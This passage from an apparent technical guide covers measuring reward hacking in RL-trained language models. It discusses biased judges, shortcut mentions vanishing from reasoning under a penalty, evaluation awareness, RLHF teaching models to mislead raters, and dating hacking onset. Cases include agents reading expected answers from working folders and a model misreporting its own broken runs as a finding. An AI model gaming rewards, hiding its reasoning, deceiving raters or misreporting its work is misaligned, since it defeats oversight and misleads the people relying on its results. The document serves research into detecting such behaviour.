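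Shared errors weaken the case for relying on a judge from a different family, though the evidence is mixed. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier judges from different providers shared about as many errors as three Gemini models did. *SynthAVE* (2026), which studied product labeling for online shops, found a correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. A judge from a different family is still the better choice, but it doesn't provide an independent second opinion. Shared errors can also lower Mahmoud's exploitation rate, which counts a false credit only if all three panel members reject it. If one member makes the same mistake as the training judge, the false credit goes uncounted.

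Strength does help. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small policies on math against judges that didn't see the correct answers. He set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, then measured

h = (F − F₀) / (1 − F₀)

where F₀ and F are the shares of wrong answers accepted before and during training. Late in training the smaller policy reached h = 0.98 against a 1.5B Qwen judge, 0.82 against a 3B one and 0.37 against a 7B one. Across all 12 combinations of policy and judge, those that were better at telling right from wrong answers at the start were fooled less deeply (a correlation of −0.69, with a 95% interval from −0.94 to −0.14).

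So accuracy measured in advance is of some use, though Liu's table might suggest otherwise. Wang measured it on the starting policies' own answers to problems with one right solution, which is closer to what the judge later evaluates. But even this accuracy is only a rough guide. Two judges with nearly equal starting accuracy on the same policy ended at 0.98 and 0.80, and judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families ranged from 0.37 to 0.85.

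### Judges that favor related models

Many evaluators use a reference judge related to the policy, which adds another bias. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether clear criteria prevent this bias. They had 12 models grade their own and each other's work on criteria that a program could also check, such as whether code passes a given test. They compared how often a judge passed its own failures with how often it passed those of unrelated models.

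On the coding tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 1.8 times as likely to excuse its own failures, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, but its few errors fell heavily in its own favor. On HealthBench, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. It was worse for criteria that penalize faults than for those that reward merits, which is a problem here because criteria against padding or false claims often penalize faults. A majority vote of five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

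Judges also favor responses from other models in their own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had judges from four open-weight families compare responses, with no judge grading its own. They measured favoritism by comparing different judges' support for the same family's responses, because comparing one judge's support for different families mostly reflects which family writes better. Qwen's responses received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other judges, a difference of 7.6 points. The difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, and adjusting for human ratings of quality didn't shrink it.

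*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the model's name removed only about 8% of the bias in judging medical answers. Not every judge is biased toward its own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found self-preference in GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, almost none in some older Claude models, and a bias against its own answers in Llama 3 8B.

A constant preference would raise every checkpoint's score equally and leave the trend intact, but the preference may change during training. In Awuni's data, over half of the measured effect disappeared after adjusting for how predictable the judge found the text, and training changes how predictable a policy's text is. The safest reference judge is unrelated to both the policy and the training judge. If using an unrelated judge for every checkpoint isn't possible, grading a few checkpoints with one as well will show whether the difference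 between the two judges' scores is changing.

### Signals that training silences

Training can also spoil a measurement by changing the text it relies on. One way to find reward hacking is to search a model's written reasoning for plans to take shortcuts. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an accident at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts reached this reasoning. The affected run was small and not part of any production model, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

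Over the run, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number unmentioned rose from about 11 to about 46. An evaluator who searched only the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

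A composite reward can cause the same accident if one of its components reads the reasoning along with the answer. The evaluator should check what text each component receives and look for shortcuts in the solutions as well as the reasoning.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test, and recent frontier models sometimes show signs of doing so. Google includes evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. If a policy answers more carefully when a prompt looks like a benchmark question, even a perfect judge's scores on those prompts will overstate how well it behaves with users. One check is to run the same measurement on benchmark prompts and on prompts worded like ordinary requests. The two sets may differ in difficulty, so a gap in scores at one checkpoint means little, but a gap that grows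 during training deserves a closer look.

### Checking the reference judge

The easiest check is to read responses. If a fault appears in a share p of responses, a random sample of n will contain at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including a fault that affects 5% of all responses, but only a 39% chance of including one that affects 1%. Reading 50 would almost certainly have exposed the refusals in Liu's experiment. Extra samples are worth reading wherever the gold score jumps, and among the highest-scoring responses.

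Adding a different kind of evaluator helps more than adding judges of the same kind. Hossain and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.07) between the errors of frontier judges and those of small open-weight ones. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the majority vote of the three best frontier judges was still more accurate than that of the mixed panel (93.3% of pairs versus 91.5%). The small judges are therefore more useful for finding responses to inspect than for outvoting the strong ones.

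Changing the judge's procedure can also help. In Zhou's experiment, a judge told to recompute the answer still accepted 72% of wrong answers, but one made to commit to its own answer before using the candidate's accepted only 1.2%. This works when there is one right answer to compare, but it is less reliable for open-ended tasks. On Arena-Hard's hard prompts, GPT-4.1 is also instructed to write its own answer first, and Liu's second policy still scored 86.2%.

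Programs can flag verdicts that need a second look. In *OmniStepBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, fixed rules flag suspicious positive scores, and a separate judge checks them against the record of what the agent did. This audit found 143 scores that the evidence didn't support.

The evaluator can also test the judge with known faults by copying good responses, adding one fault to each copy, and mixing the copies among the real responses so that nothing marks them as tests. Suppose the evaluator of the health model does this with 100 answers for each fault, and the reference judge scores the faulty copy below the original in 96 cases of padding, 90 cases of an invented dose and 35 cases of a needless refusal. The judge is reliable on padding and invented doses, but it usually scores a needless refusal at least as high as the good answer, so its scores can't be trusted on refusals.

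The planted set should include crude failures, such as empty or cut-off answers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that strong judges sometimes accept responses with no content. The set should also include altered responses from late checkpoints, because a judge that catches an error in the starting model's prose may miss the same error in the trained model's. Evaluators who adjust the judge's instructions after a failure need fresh examples to test the new version. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a judge tuned to agree with people on 80% of a small sample agreed with them on only 51.9% of the full set. Planted responses can't test for faults that nobody has thought of.

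Finally, the evaluation should include measures that no judge computes. These include people's ratings, which the next section covers, and simple statistics such as the share of harmless requests refused, the length of responses, and the share of responses that begin with the same line. In Liu's experiment, the number of refusals would have risen sharply while both judges' scores were improving. For tasks with a right answer, a hidden check like Zhou's is even better, as long as the policy can't reach it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* describes agents that found earlier evaluation results in their working folders and read the expected answers. Those runs all scored 100%, compared with 35.3% to 88.9% for clean runs, so a sudden perfect score is a reason to inspect the logs.

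## Held-out evaluation by people

A reference judge's score is a substitute for people's opinions, so an evaluator eventually has to ask people directly. Raters compare or score responses to held-out prompts without knowing which checkpoint produced each response. This is too slow and expensive to do at more than a few checkpoints. People notice problems that automatic scores don't reflect, but a policy can learn to mislead people too.

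### Code that passes its tests

The clearest evidence that reviewers notice things automatic scores do not capture comes from software. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects. An AI agent's patch counts as correct if it passes a set of unit tests. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, published *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* in 2026. A PR, or pull request, is a proposal to add a patch to a project. In the study, four maintainers, who decide what goes into such projects, reviewed 296 patches that five models wrote for 95 problems in three projects.

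The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. Along with the models' patches, they reviewed 47 that people had written and the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these, and METR divided the models' acceptance rates by that figure to adjust for noise. For example, if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 34/68, or 50%.

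The adjusted acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test pass rate (standard error 2.7). Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. Even after the adjustment, roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been accepted into the project.

Some of the rejected patches were verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests don't check. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the problem, so the reviewers also caught errors that the tests were supposed to catch. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests written for one change can also reject other valid solutions. This was rare in METR's sample, where maintainers looked at patches that had failed the tests for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one problem.

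The gap appeared in all three projects. It seemed to grow by 9.6 points a year as newer models came out, but this trend is weak. The estimated growth fell to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) gives more detail on what such patches lack, from a much smaller sample. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's researchers reviewed 15 of its patches and found none ready to merge. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar problems, and one got the core function wrong. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix each of the four, while the original tasks had taken maintainers 1.3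 hours on average. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post, *METR Research Update*, points out that this model was notorious for ignoring what users wanted, so other models might have done better.

Both studies show how much a reviewer's standard can differ from a test suite's, but neither compares a model before and after reinforcement learning. To find out whether training increased the difference, an evaluator has to repeat the review at several checkpoints.

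### Hand-graded real work

The same problem affects comparisons based on many benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI gives models tasks from its own work and grades the results by hand. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on such tasks. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

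In an earlier round, the grades and the index differed slightly on two leading models. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%, while *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts them three points apart on the index. Each model got one attempt at each of the round's 11 tasks, which is a small sample for ranking two models.

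The earlier round also shows that an average score isn't enough, even when people do the grading. The score was the share of rubric items that a model's work met, and Hong and colleagues note that Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the outputs that averaged 65%. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a token limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Evaluators should therefore judge whether a response is usable as well as count the criteria it meets.

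### Training can mislead people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether a policy can learn to fool people without anyone intending it. (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward imitates people's judgments.) They used two tasks with known right answers:

- **Question answering.** The policy chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right.
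- **Programming.** The policy wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

The question-answering policy started from a Llama 2 model and the programming policy from a DeepSeek model, both with 7 billion parameters. For each task, evaluators saw responses to 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The figures below are percentages, except for the change in approval, which is in percentage points.

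| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts | Wrong responses approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
| Questions, reward from general chat preferences | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. In the first case, evaluators were wrong more than half the time after training. Carelessness alone does not explain their errors, because they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and they spent slightly longer checking the trained policy's programs than those written before training.

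The programming result is the most relevant to composite rewards, because its reward was a program. In a pilot study, Wen and colleagues noticed that evaluators relied on a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so they rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The policy learned to write wrong programs that passed the evaluators' new tests. One of these passed 26.8% of the full test suite, less than half as many tests as the starting policy's program, but it passed every test the evaluator tried. The wrong programs also became more complex and had fewer helper functions, so evaluators found them harder to read and depended more on testing. People who check responses the way the reward does are likely to miss the same faults.

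The size of the effect may not carry over to other settings. The models were small by current standards, the time limits were tight, and evaluators judged only whether answers were correct. The question-answering policy also may not have been given the whole passage. The paper's summary of its training data lists only the question and answer options as input, though some of the policy's arguments quote the passage. A policy that was given little of the text can't become much more accurate, so persuasion may be the easiest way to raise its reward. This concern doesn't apply to the programming result, because the policy was given the whole problem.

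When Wen and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose, and approval of wrong responses rose much less than before. But the arguments in the question-answering task became unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2024 that training a policy only for correct answers to grade-school math problems could also make its solutions harder to follow. When they added training to convince a small model that checked the solutions, people with limited time became better at checking the policy's correct solutions.

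Legibility, or how easily a person can check a response, is therefore another quality that the reward does not check. It doesn't always decline. In Wen's programming task, rewarding true correctness left raters more confident and better calibrated. An evaluator can measure legibility by including some prompts with known answers and recording, for each checkpoint, how often raters are right, how long they take and how often they are unsure. If raters approve more wrong answers at later checkpoints, a rise in their overall preference for those checkpoints is weak evidence that the responses have improved.

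### Running the comparison

Comparing each checkpoint with the starting policy gives all the results a common reference point. Three checkpoints are usually enough for a first look:

1. One from early in training, before any expected decline.
2. The one with the highest score from the reference judge, since this is the one a developer would probably release.
3. The last one, where the reward is usually highest.

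If people already prefer the starting policy at the early checkpoint, quality may have declined long before the reference judge's score peaked.

The prompts should be a random sample of those the reference judge grades, and the same for all three checkpoints. Each pair contains one response from the starting policy and one from the checkpoint, in random order. Raters shouldn't know what the training was meant to improve. They may still recognize the trained model by the length or style of its responses, so it is worth asking them at the end whether they could tell which responses were from it.

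Wen and colleagues never showed an evaluator the same question twice, because people may judge better the second time. METR's maintainers saw the same problem several times, with patches from different models, so METR checked whether this made them stricter or more lenient. It found no sign of either. The chance of acceptance changed by 1.6 points from one wave of reviews to the next, with a standard error of 3.7.

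Who should rate depends on the quality being measured. For the health model, ordinary users can judge whether an answer is clear or too long, but a clinician should check the doses. Relevant experience alone isn't enough. Wen and colleagues hired 45 people for question answering and kept 35 after a trial, and for programming they kept 10 of 20. They dropped people who agreed blindly with the model, wrote careless tests or submitted evaluations that looked like ChatGPT had written them.

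A time limit favors responses whose faults take long to find. Ryu's trained medical model wrote about 9,200 characters per answer, and the starting model wrote about 2,400. At six characters per word and 250 words a minute, reading both answers takes almost eight minutes, so a rater with a ten-minute limit would have about two minutes left to check facts. Raters should have time to look things up and should note the source for each error they report. They shouldn't paste the responses into a chatbot, because the ratings would then reflect the chatbot's judgment instead of their own. Wen's interface for the programming task disabled copying for this reason.

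Raters first say which response they would rather have received, then rate both responses from 1 to 7 on each named quality. Asking for the preference first keeps the list of qualities from influencing it. The separate ratings are necessary because people's overall preference, like a judge model's, can hide a decline in a particular quality. They also show when both responses are poor, which a preference alone can't show.

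On METR's form, maintainers gave a decision, the main reason for any rejection, their confidence, and an estimate of how much of the work toward an acceptable patch was already done. These estimates helped to explain the 68% acceptance rate for patches by people. On average, maintainers thought these patches were 90% of the way to being acceptable, which suggests that much of the disagreement was about small remaining changes.

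### Noisy ratings and the pull of style

A skeptic could say that ratings like these are too unreliable to justify overruling a strong judge. Maintainers rejected a third of the patches that their own projects had accepted, and in Wen's programming task, two people's verdicts on a program correlated at only 0.63. People also like confident, well-organized text.

Random errors are the smaller problem. Suppose the starting policy's response is better in a share *p* of pairs, and raters pick the wrong one at random in a share *e*. They will prefer the starting policy in

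p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

of the pairs. If p is 0.8 and e is 0.2, this is 0.68. Random errors pull the result toward a tie, but they can't reverse it as long as e is below one half. More ratings then make the estimate more precise, and a later section covers how many an evaluator needs.

Raters' preference for polished writing can reverse the result. If the starting policy's response is better in 80% of pairs, but raters choose the other response in half of those because it is more polished, they will prefer the starting policy in only 40% of pairs, assuming they make no other errors. Collecting more ratings won't help, because they will have the same bias.

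The evidence only partly supports the common argument that experts with time and tools make different mistakes from a judge model, so the two together catch more than either alone. METR's maintainers found faults that the tests had missed. But Wen's programmers, who had ten minutes and could run the code, still approved almost half of the wrong programs the model wrote after training. More time probably helps. The right answers in Wen's question-answering task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, while people with three minutes were wrong at least 40% of the time. But the people without a limit also didn't have to read a misleading argument, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of time.

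The evaluator can use the planted faults from the previous section to test whether a particular group of raters is swayed by style. If clinicians prefer the original answer to a copy with an invented dose in 95 of 100 pairs, the evaluator can trust their accuracy ratings.

### Checking the reference judge against people

People can rate only a few hundred responses, but these can show how far to trust a judge that grades thousands. The judge and the raters compare the same pairs with the same question, and the evaluator calculates how often they agree. Raw agreement can be misleading when one answer is common. If the judge and the raters each prefer the trained model in 80% of pairs, they would agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

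κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

With an observed agreement of 80%, κ is 0.12/0.32, or 0.375, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

A judge can't be expected to agree with people much better than they agree with each other, so two people should rate some of the pairs independently. But a judge that reaches this level may still be wrong. In Wen's programming task, the two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with people's verdicts, close to the 0.63 between two people, while true correctness had a correlation of only 0.49 with those verdicts. Training on this reward taught the policy to exploit the mistakes people had in common.

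The comparison should be separate for each checkpoint, because the judge's errors may grow as the policy changes. Here is an invented result for the health model, with the percentage of pairs in which the trained model won:

| Checkpoint | Judge | People | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 58 | 56 | 2 |
| Judge's peak | 66 | 57 | 9 |
| Last | 65 | 44 | 21 |

The judge's results suggest that quality leveled off, but people's preferences show that it declined until the last checkpoint was worse than the starting policy. Averaging the judge's agreement with people over all three checkpoints would have hidden that the judge was accurate at first and became unreliable later.

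The human sample can also correct the judge's result on a larger set of prompts:

corrected result = judge on all prompts + (people on the sample − judge on the sample)

Suppose the judge prefers the last checkpoint on 67% of 1,000 prompts. Using the table's figures for the sample, the corrected result is 67 + (44 − 65) = 46%. This correction works only if the sample is random. Pairs where the judge and the raters disagree are the most useful ones to read, but a sample of only those pairs would exaggerate the judge's errors. The evaluator should calculate the same correction for each named quality, since a judge may assess concision reliably but factual accuracy poorly.

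### A worked budget

Suppose the health developer wants 300 blind pairs at each of the three checkpoints, 900 in all. The responses are about as long as in Mahmoud's medical experiment, so a clinician needs about five minutes to read a pair and has five more to check facts and fill in the form. Clinicians cost $100 an hour, and a coordinator costs $60. A second clinician rates 60 of the pairs at each checkpoint, and a third of the 18 candidates fail a one-hour trial. The hourly rates are assumptions, and actual prices vary widely.

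| Item | Calculation | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ratings | 900 × 10 minutes | 150 | $15,000 |
| Second ratings | 180 × 10 minutes | 30 | $3,000 |
| Trial for raters | 18 × 1 hour | 18 | $1,800 |
| Setup and supervision | – | 40 | $2,400 |
| **Total** | | **238** | **$22,200** |

The 12 clinicians who pass the trial would each rate 90 pairs, which is about 15 hours of work. By comparison, the earlier estimate for regrading 30 checkpoints with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was $720, so the judge covers the whole run and people cover three points on it.

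Splitting the work between ordinary users and clinicians would cut the cost from $18,000 to $12,900 and make the fact-checking far more thorough. Wen and colleagues paid $1.50 to $3 for a three-minute verdict on a question, or $30 to $60 an hour. At $30 an hour, ordinary users could give all 1,080 ratings of preference, clarity and concision for $5,400. For another $7,500, clinicians could spend half an hour on each of 50 pairs per checkpoint, checking every factual claim. With only 50 pairs per checkpoint, though, they would detect only a large change in accuracy.

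## Finding when reward and quality part during training

People's ratings at three checkpoints can confirm that quality fell, but they can't pinpoint when the decline began. A developer who knows when it began can return to an earlier checkpoint and look for the cause in the responses that became common around that time. A score from the end of the run may not reveal the decline at all. In the medical run that Mahmoud and colleagues trained with the cheaper judge, the panel's final score was below its peak but still well above where it started.

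Final scores can also mislead developers who are comparing training methods. In the science runs by Yang and colleagues, dropping about half of each rubric raised the peak gold score by about two points and the score at step 600 by about seven. The gain was larger at step 600 because the change mostly slowed the decline after the peak.

### Setting up the tracking

The evaluation interval limits how precisely anyone can date a change. Yang and colleagues graded the policy every 20 steps and Mahmoud and colleagues every 25, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* validated most of its models every 50. Fifty steps can be too coarse, since in one experiment described below, a shortcut's prevalence rose from 20% to 60% in 18 steps.

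Saving a checkpoint usually takes fewer resources than grading one, so an evaluator can save often and grade selectively. A 600-step run with a checkpoint every 20 steps has 31 checkpoints, including the starting policy. Grading every 100 steps takes seven evaluations. If the gold score seems to peak at step 200, grading the eight other checkpoints between steps 100 and 300 locates the peak to within about 20 steps, for a total of 15 evaluations. This method can miss a fall and recovery in quality between two checkpoints graded in the first pass.

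Responses from training can't replace answers to the fixed held-out prompts. They require no extra generation, but each step uses different prompts, so a batch of easy ones can look like progress.

The proxy and gold scores belong on one plot against the training step, with the unchecked qualities plotted below them. The proxy curve should be the training judge's score on the held-out prompts rather than the logged training reward, which may include other terms. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, for example, the training reward included a penalty of up to 0.5 for responses longer than 4,096 tokens, which the validation scores left out. If responses grew past that length, the logged reward could fall while the judge's score stayed the same.

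The evaluator should write down a stopping rule before the run starts. For the health model, it might be to grade 500 fixed prompts every 20 steps and stop if either of these happens at two evaluations in a row:

- The gold score is more than 0.02 below its highest earlier value, while the proxy score is higher than it was at that point.
- Rated concision is more than 1 point below its starting value.

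The developer then returns to the checkpoint with the highest gold score among those that stayed within the concision limit. Requiring two evaluations adds 20 steps of training, but it keeps one unlucky sample from ending the run. Over thirty evaluations, the rule still has many opportunities to trigger by chance, a problem the next section covers. Without a written rule, anyone who wants the run to continue can dismiss each drop as a fluctuation.

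### Onset with a known bias

It is hard to test a rule for dating the onset on an ordinary run, because nobody knows the right answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) solves this with a test environment called CHERRL, in which the researchers add a known bias to the reward. One judge scores each response against a rubric, from 0 to 1. Another judge looks only for one particular feature, and the policy trains on

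J_biased = J_clean + 0.5b

where b is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not. The biased score is the proxy score, and the clean score serves as the gold score.

The features were certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the response itself, and a fixed three-part format. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on each of them with two sets of prompts, VerInstruct for instruction following and HealthBench for health questions, making eight runs. They measured two things at every step t:

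G(t) = average of (J_biased − J_clean) over all responses

M(t) = percentage of high-scoring responses that use the shortcut

The bonus is either 0.5 or nothing, so G is half the share of responses that earn it. For example, a G of 0.10 means that 20% of responses earn the bonus. A response counts as high-scoring if its biased score is at least 0.99. Responses that earn the bonus need a clean score of only 0.49 to reach that threshold, so shortcuts will usually be more common in this group than among all responses. To calculate M, the researchers use fixed text patterns to identify the shortcut, and they leave M undefined at steps with fewer than 20 high-scoring responses.

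They date the onset as follows:

1. Replace each value of G and M with its average over five steps, from t − 2 to t + 2.
2. Find the first step at which both averages reach their thresholds.
3. Repeat this for every combination of three thresholds for G (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and four for M (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%).
4. Take the most common of the 12 answers as the reference onset, or the earlier one if there is a tie. The earliest and latest answers give an interval.

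Here is an invented run of ten steps. At the ends, the averages use whatever steps are available.

| Step | Clean score | G | Smoothed G | M (%) | Smoothed M (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.070 | 10 | 16.0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.065 | 12 | 15.0 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.066 | 26 | 15.4 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.076 | 12 | 17.8 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.088 | 17 | 20.8 |
| 6 | 0.54 | 0.09 | 0.090 | 22 | 21.8 |
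| 7 | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.108 | 27 | 26.2 |
| 8 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.126 | 31 | 30.4 |
| 9 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.135 | 34 | 32.5 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.143 | 38 | 34.3 |

With thresholds of 0.10 and 20%, the onset is step 7. Without smoothing, the spike at step 3 would have passed both thresholds. Two of the 12 combinations give step 5, four give step 7 and six give step 8. The reference onset is therefore step 8, with an interval from step 5 to step 8.

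Other definitions give different results for the same run. The clean score peaked at step 6, which is the step that matters for choosing a checkpoint. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) defines the onset as the first step at which at least half of sampled responses hack the reward. In the example, only 32% earn the bonus at step 10, so the run has no onset yet by that definition. An evaluator who picks a definition after seeing the curves can change the onset step or report no onset at all.

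CHERRL's definition of reward hacking requires that quality has stopped improving, but its rule identifies when a shortcut spreads and does not check for this. For a quality that the reward does not check, it makes sense to add a third condition, that the gold score is flat or falling.

The clean score also has errors. When two of the researchers graded responses from 24 steps by hand, their scores differed from the clean judge's by 0.095 on average. These errors don't affect G, because the clean score cancels out of the subtraction, but they make small drops in the clean score hard to interpret.

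### When the shortcuts appeared

Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. In the table, the main benchmark is IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and HealthBench for the others. Before training, Qwen3-4B scored 31.7 on IFBench, 42.8 on HealthBench and 10.3 on Arena-Hard.

| Prompts | Shortcut | Onset (interval) | Odds ratio | Main benchmark | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | None added | – | – | 33.3 | 8.5 |
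| VerInstruct | Certain words | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 | 27.3 | 9.5 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 | 27.3 | 7.0 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 | 23.7 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | None added | – | – | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| HealthBench | Warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 | 43.2 | 10.7 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 | 44.4 | 10.5 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 | 36.1 | 8.5 |

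On the main benchmark, every model that learned a shortcut scored lower than the model trained on the same prompts without an added bias. But two of the HealthBench models still scored higher than the starting policy. An evaluator who compared only the start and end of those runs would have reported an improvement and missed that the shortcut had lowered the final score by three or four points.

Scores on Arena-Hard often did not decline. The VerInstruct model that learned to praise itself scored 10.5, above both the starting policy and the model trained without an added bias. The researchers suspect that the judge on that benchmark gives higher scores for some of the same features. On a third benchmark, WritingBench, all six models trained with an added bias fell from 4.5 to 4.0 or lower, but those trained without one also fell, to 4.4 and 4.1, so the shortcuts explain only part of the decline.

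Self-praise appeared last on both sets of prompts but coincided with the lowest score on the main benchmark each time, so a late onset didn't mean less damage.

Some onsets were sharp and others gradual. The format shortcut spread slowly, and its interval covers 142 steps. This is probably because Qwen3-4B produced the format only 66% of the time even when asked for it directly, compared with at least 95% for the other features. When a change is gradual, an evaluator should report the interval, because a single step would suggest too much precision.

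The two runs without hacking rewarded a warm closing on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers think these features were too rare in those tasks for the policy to discover them in time. So a judge can have an exploitable bias even if the policy in one run never exploits it.

The researchers use the odds ratio in the table to explain why some shortcuts appear sooner. Using the first 60 steps, they divided the odds that a good response (one with a clean score above 0.5) has the feature by the odds that any other response has it. If 10% of good responses and 17% of the others praise themselves, the ratio is (0.10/0.90) / (0.17/0.83), or 0.54. Features with a ratio near 1 mostly spread early, and those near 0.5 spread late. This is probably because training reinforces whole responses, so a feature that often appears in good responses becomes more common along with them.

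The pattern comes from only six runs, and a follow-up test complicates it. The researchers repeated two of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 instead of 0.5. A larger bonus made the onset earlier, moving it from step 133 to step 70 for certain words on HealthBench. But with both new bonuses, the format shortcut on VerInstruct appeared much later than the HealthBench words, despite its higher odds ratio. The two runs used different prompts, so this isn't a clean comparison, but the odds ratio looks more useful for deciding which shortcuts to check first than for predicting when they will appear.

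### Dating the onset from training logs

In a real training run, there is no clean score to subtract. The CHERRL researchers therefore built an AI agent that uses the training log to find when reward and quality began to diverge. The agent receives the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores for each step, but not the clean scores or the identity of the shortcut. It can read responses, calculate statistics and run Python code. When it worked well, it compared early and late responses, guessed what the shortcut was, measured how common it was across the run, and then searched the steps where it was becoming more common.

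When the agent ran on Qwen3.5-plus, its onset estimates differed from the reference onsets by a total of 120 steps over the six runs. The gradual format run accounted for 82 of those steps, though the agent's estimate for that run, step 383, was still inside the interval. Claude Code, a general coding agent, had total errors of 198 to 420 steps on the same logs, depending on the model it used.

The researchers also tested simpler monitors, which read three responses and their reasoning at each of 16 evenly spaced steps and judged each step separately. These missed three of the six runs, all on HealthBench. On the three runs they caught, their errors totaled 217 steps, compared with 102 for the agent. A version that also received the scores had a total error of 300 steps. These monitors are at a disadvantage because a warm closing line looks harmless in any one response and becomes suspicious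 only when most responses have one and earlier responses didn't.

Looking only at the endpoints of training can also misdate reward hacking. In a trial with a weaker model, the agent mostly compared the first and last checkpoints of the VerInstruct run that rewarded certain words. It correctly recognized the hacking but dated it to step 631, the last checkpoint, instead of step 116.

The agent costs about 5 cents per run, so a developer could afford to use it on every run. But all six test runs contained hacking, so the tests didn't measure how often the agent raises a false alarm. It also worked from finished logs, and each run had only one added bias. The agent can also get the date right and the explanation wrong. With a different model, it dated the self-praise on HealthBench to within one step but wrongly attributed it to a formatting template.

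### Variation between identical runs

The onset in one run is a poor guide to when to stop the next. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on programming problems with deliberate loopholes, one of which let the policy write the function that tested its own code. They ran eight training recipes ten times each, changing only the random seed. Even when they used five runs of a recipe to estimate the median onset of the other five, the average error was 23.5%, or 47 steps for a median onset at step 200.

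A simulator reduced the error to 11.3%. For each training prompt, it stores the probabilities of a correct solution, a hack and any other result. It draws a batch of simulated responses, updates the probabilities as training would, and repeats this until the run ends. The researchers fitted the updates to ten real runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then simulated each recipe for a 4-billion-parameter model 100 times to get a range of onset dates.

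How often the policy hacked before training didn't determine the onset. Sampling more responses per prompt made the onset earlier, probably because a rare hack is then more likely to appear and earn a reward. Putting easy problems first also led to an earlier onset than many other orders. The researchers used the simulator to choose four other orders, which delayed the onset in real training by an average of 96.6% compared with four standard orders.

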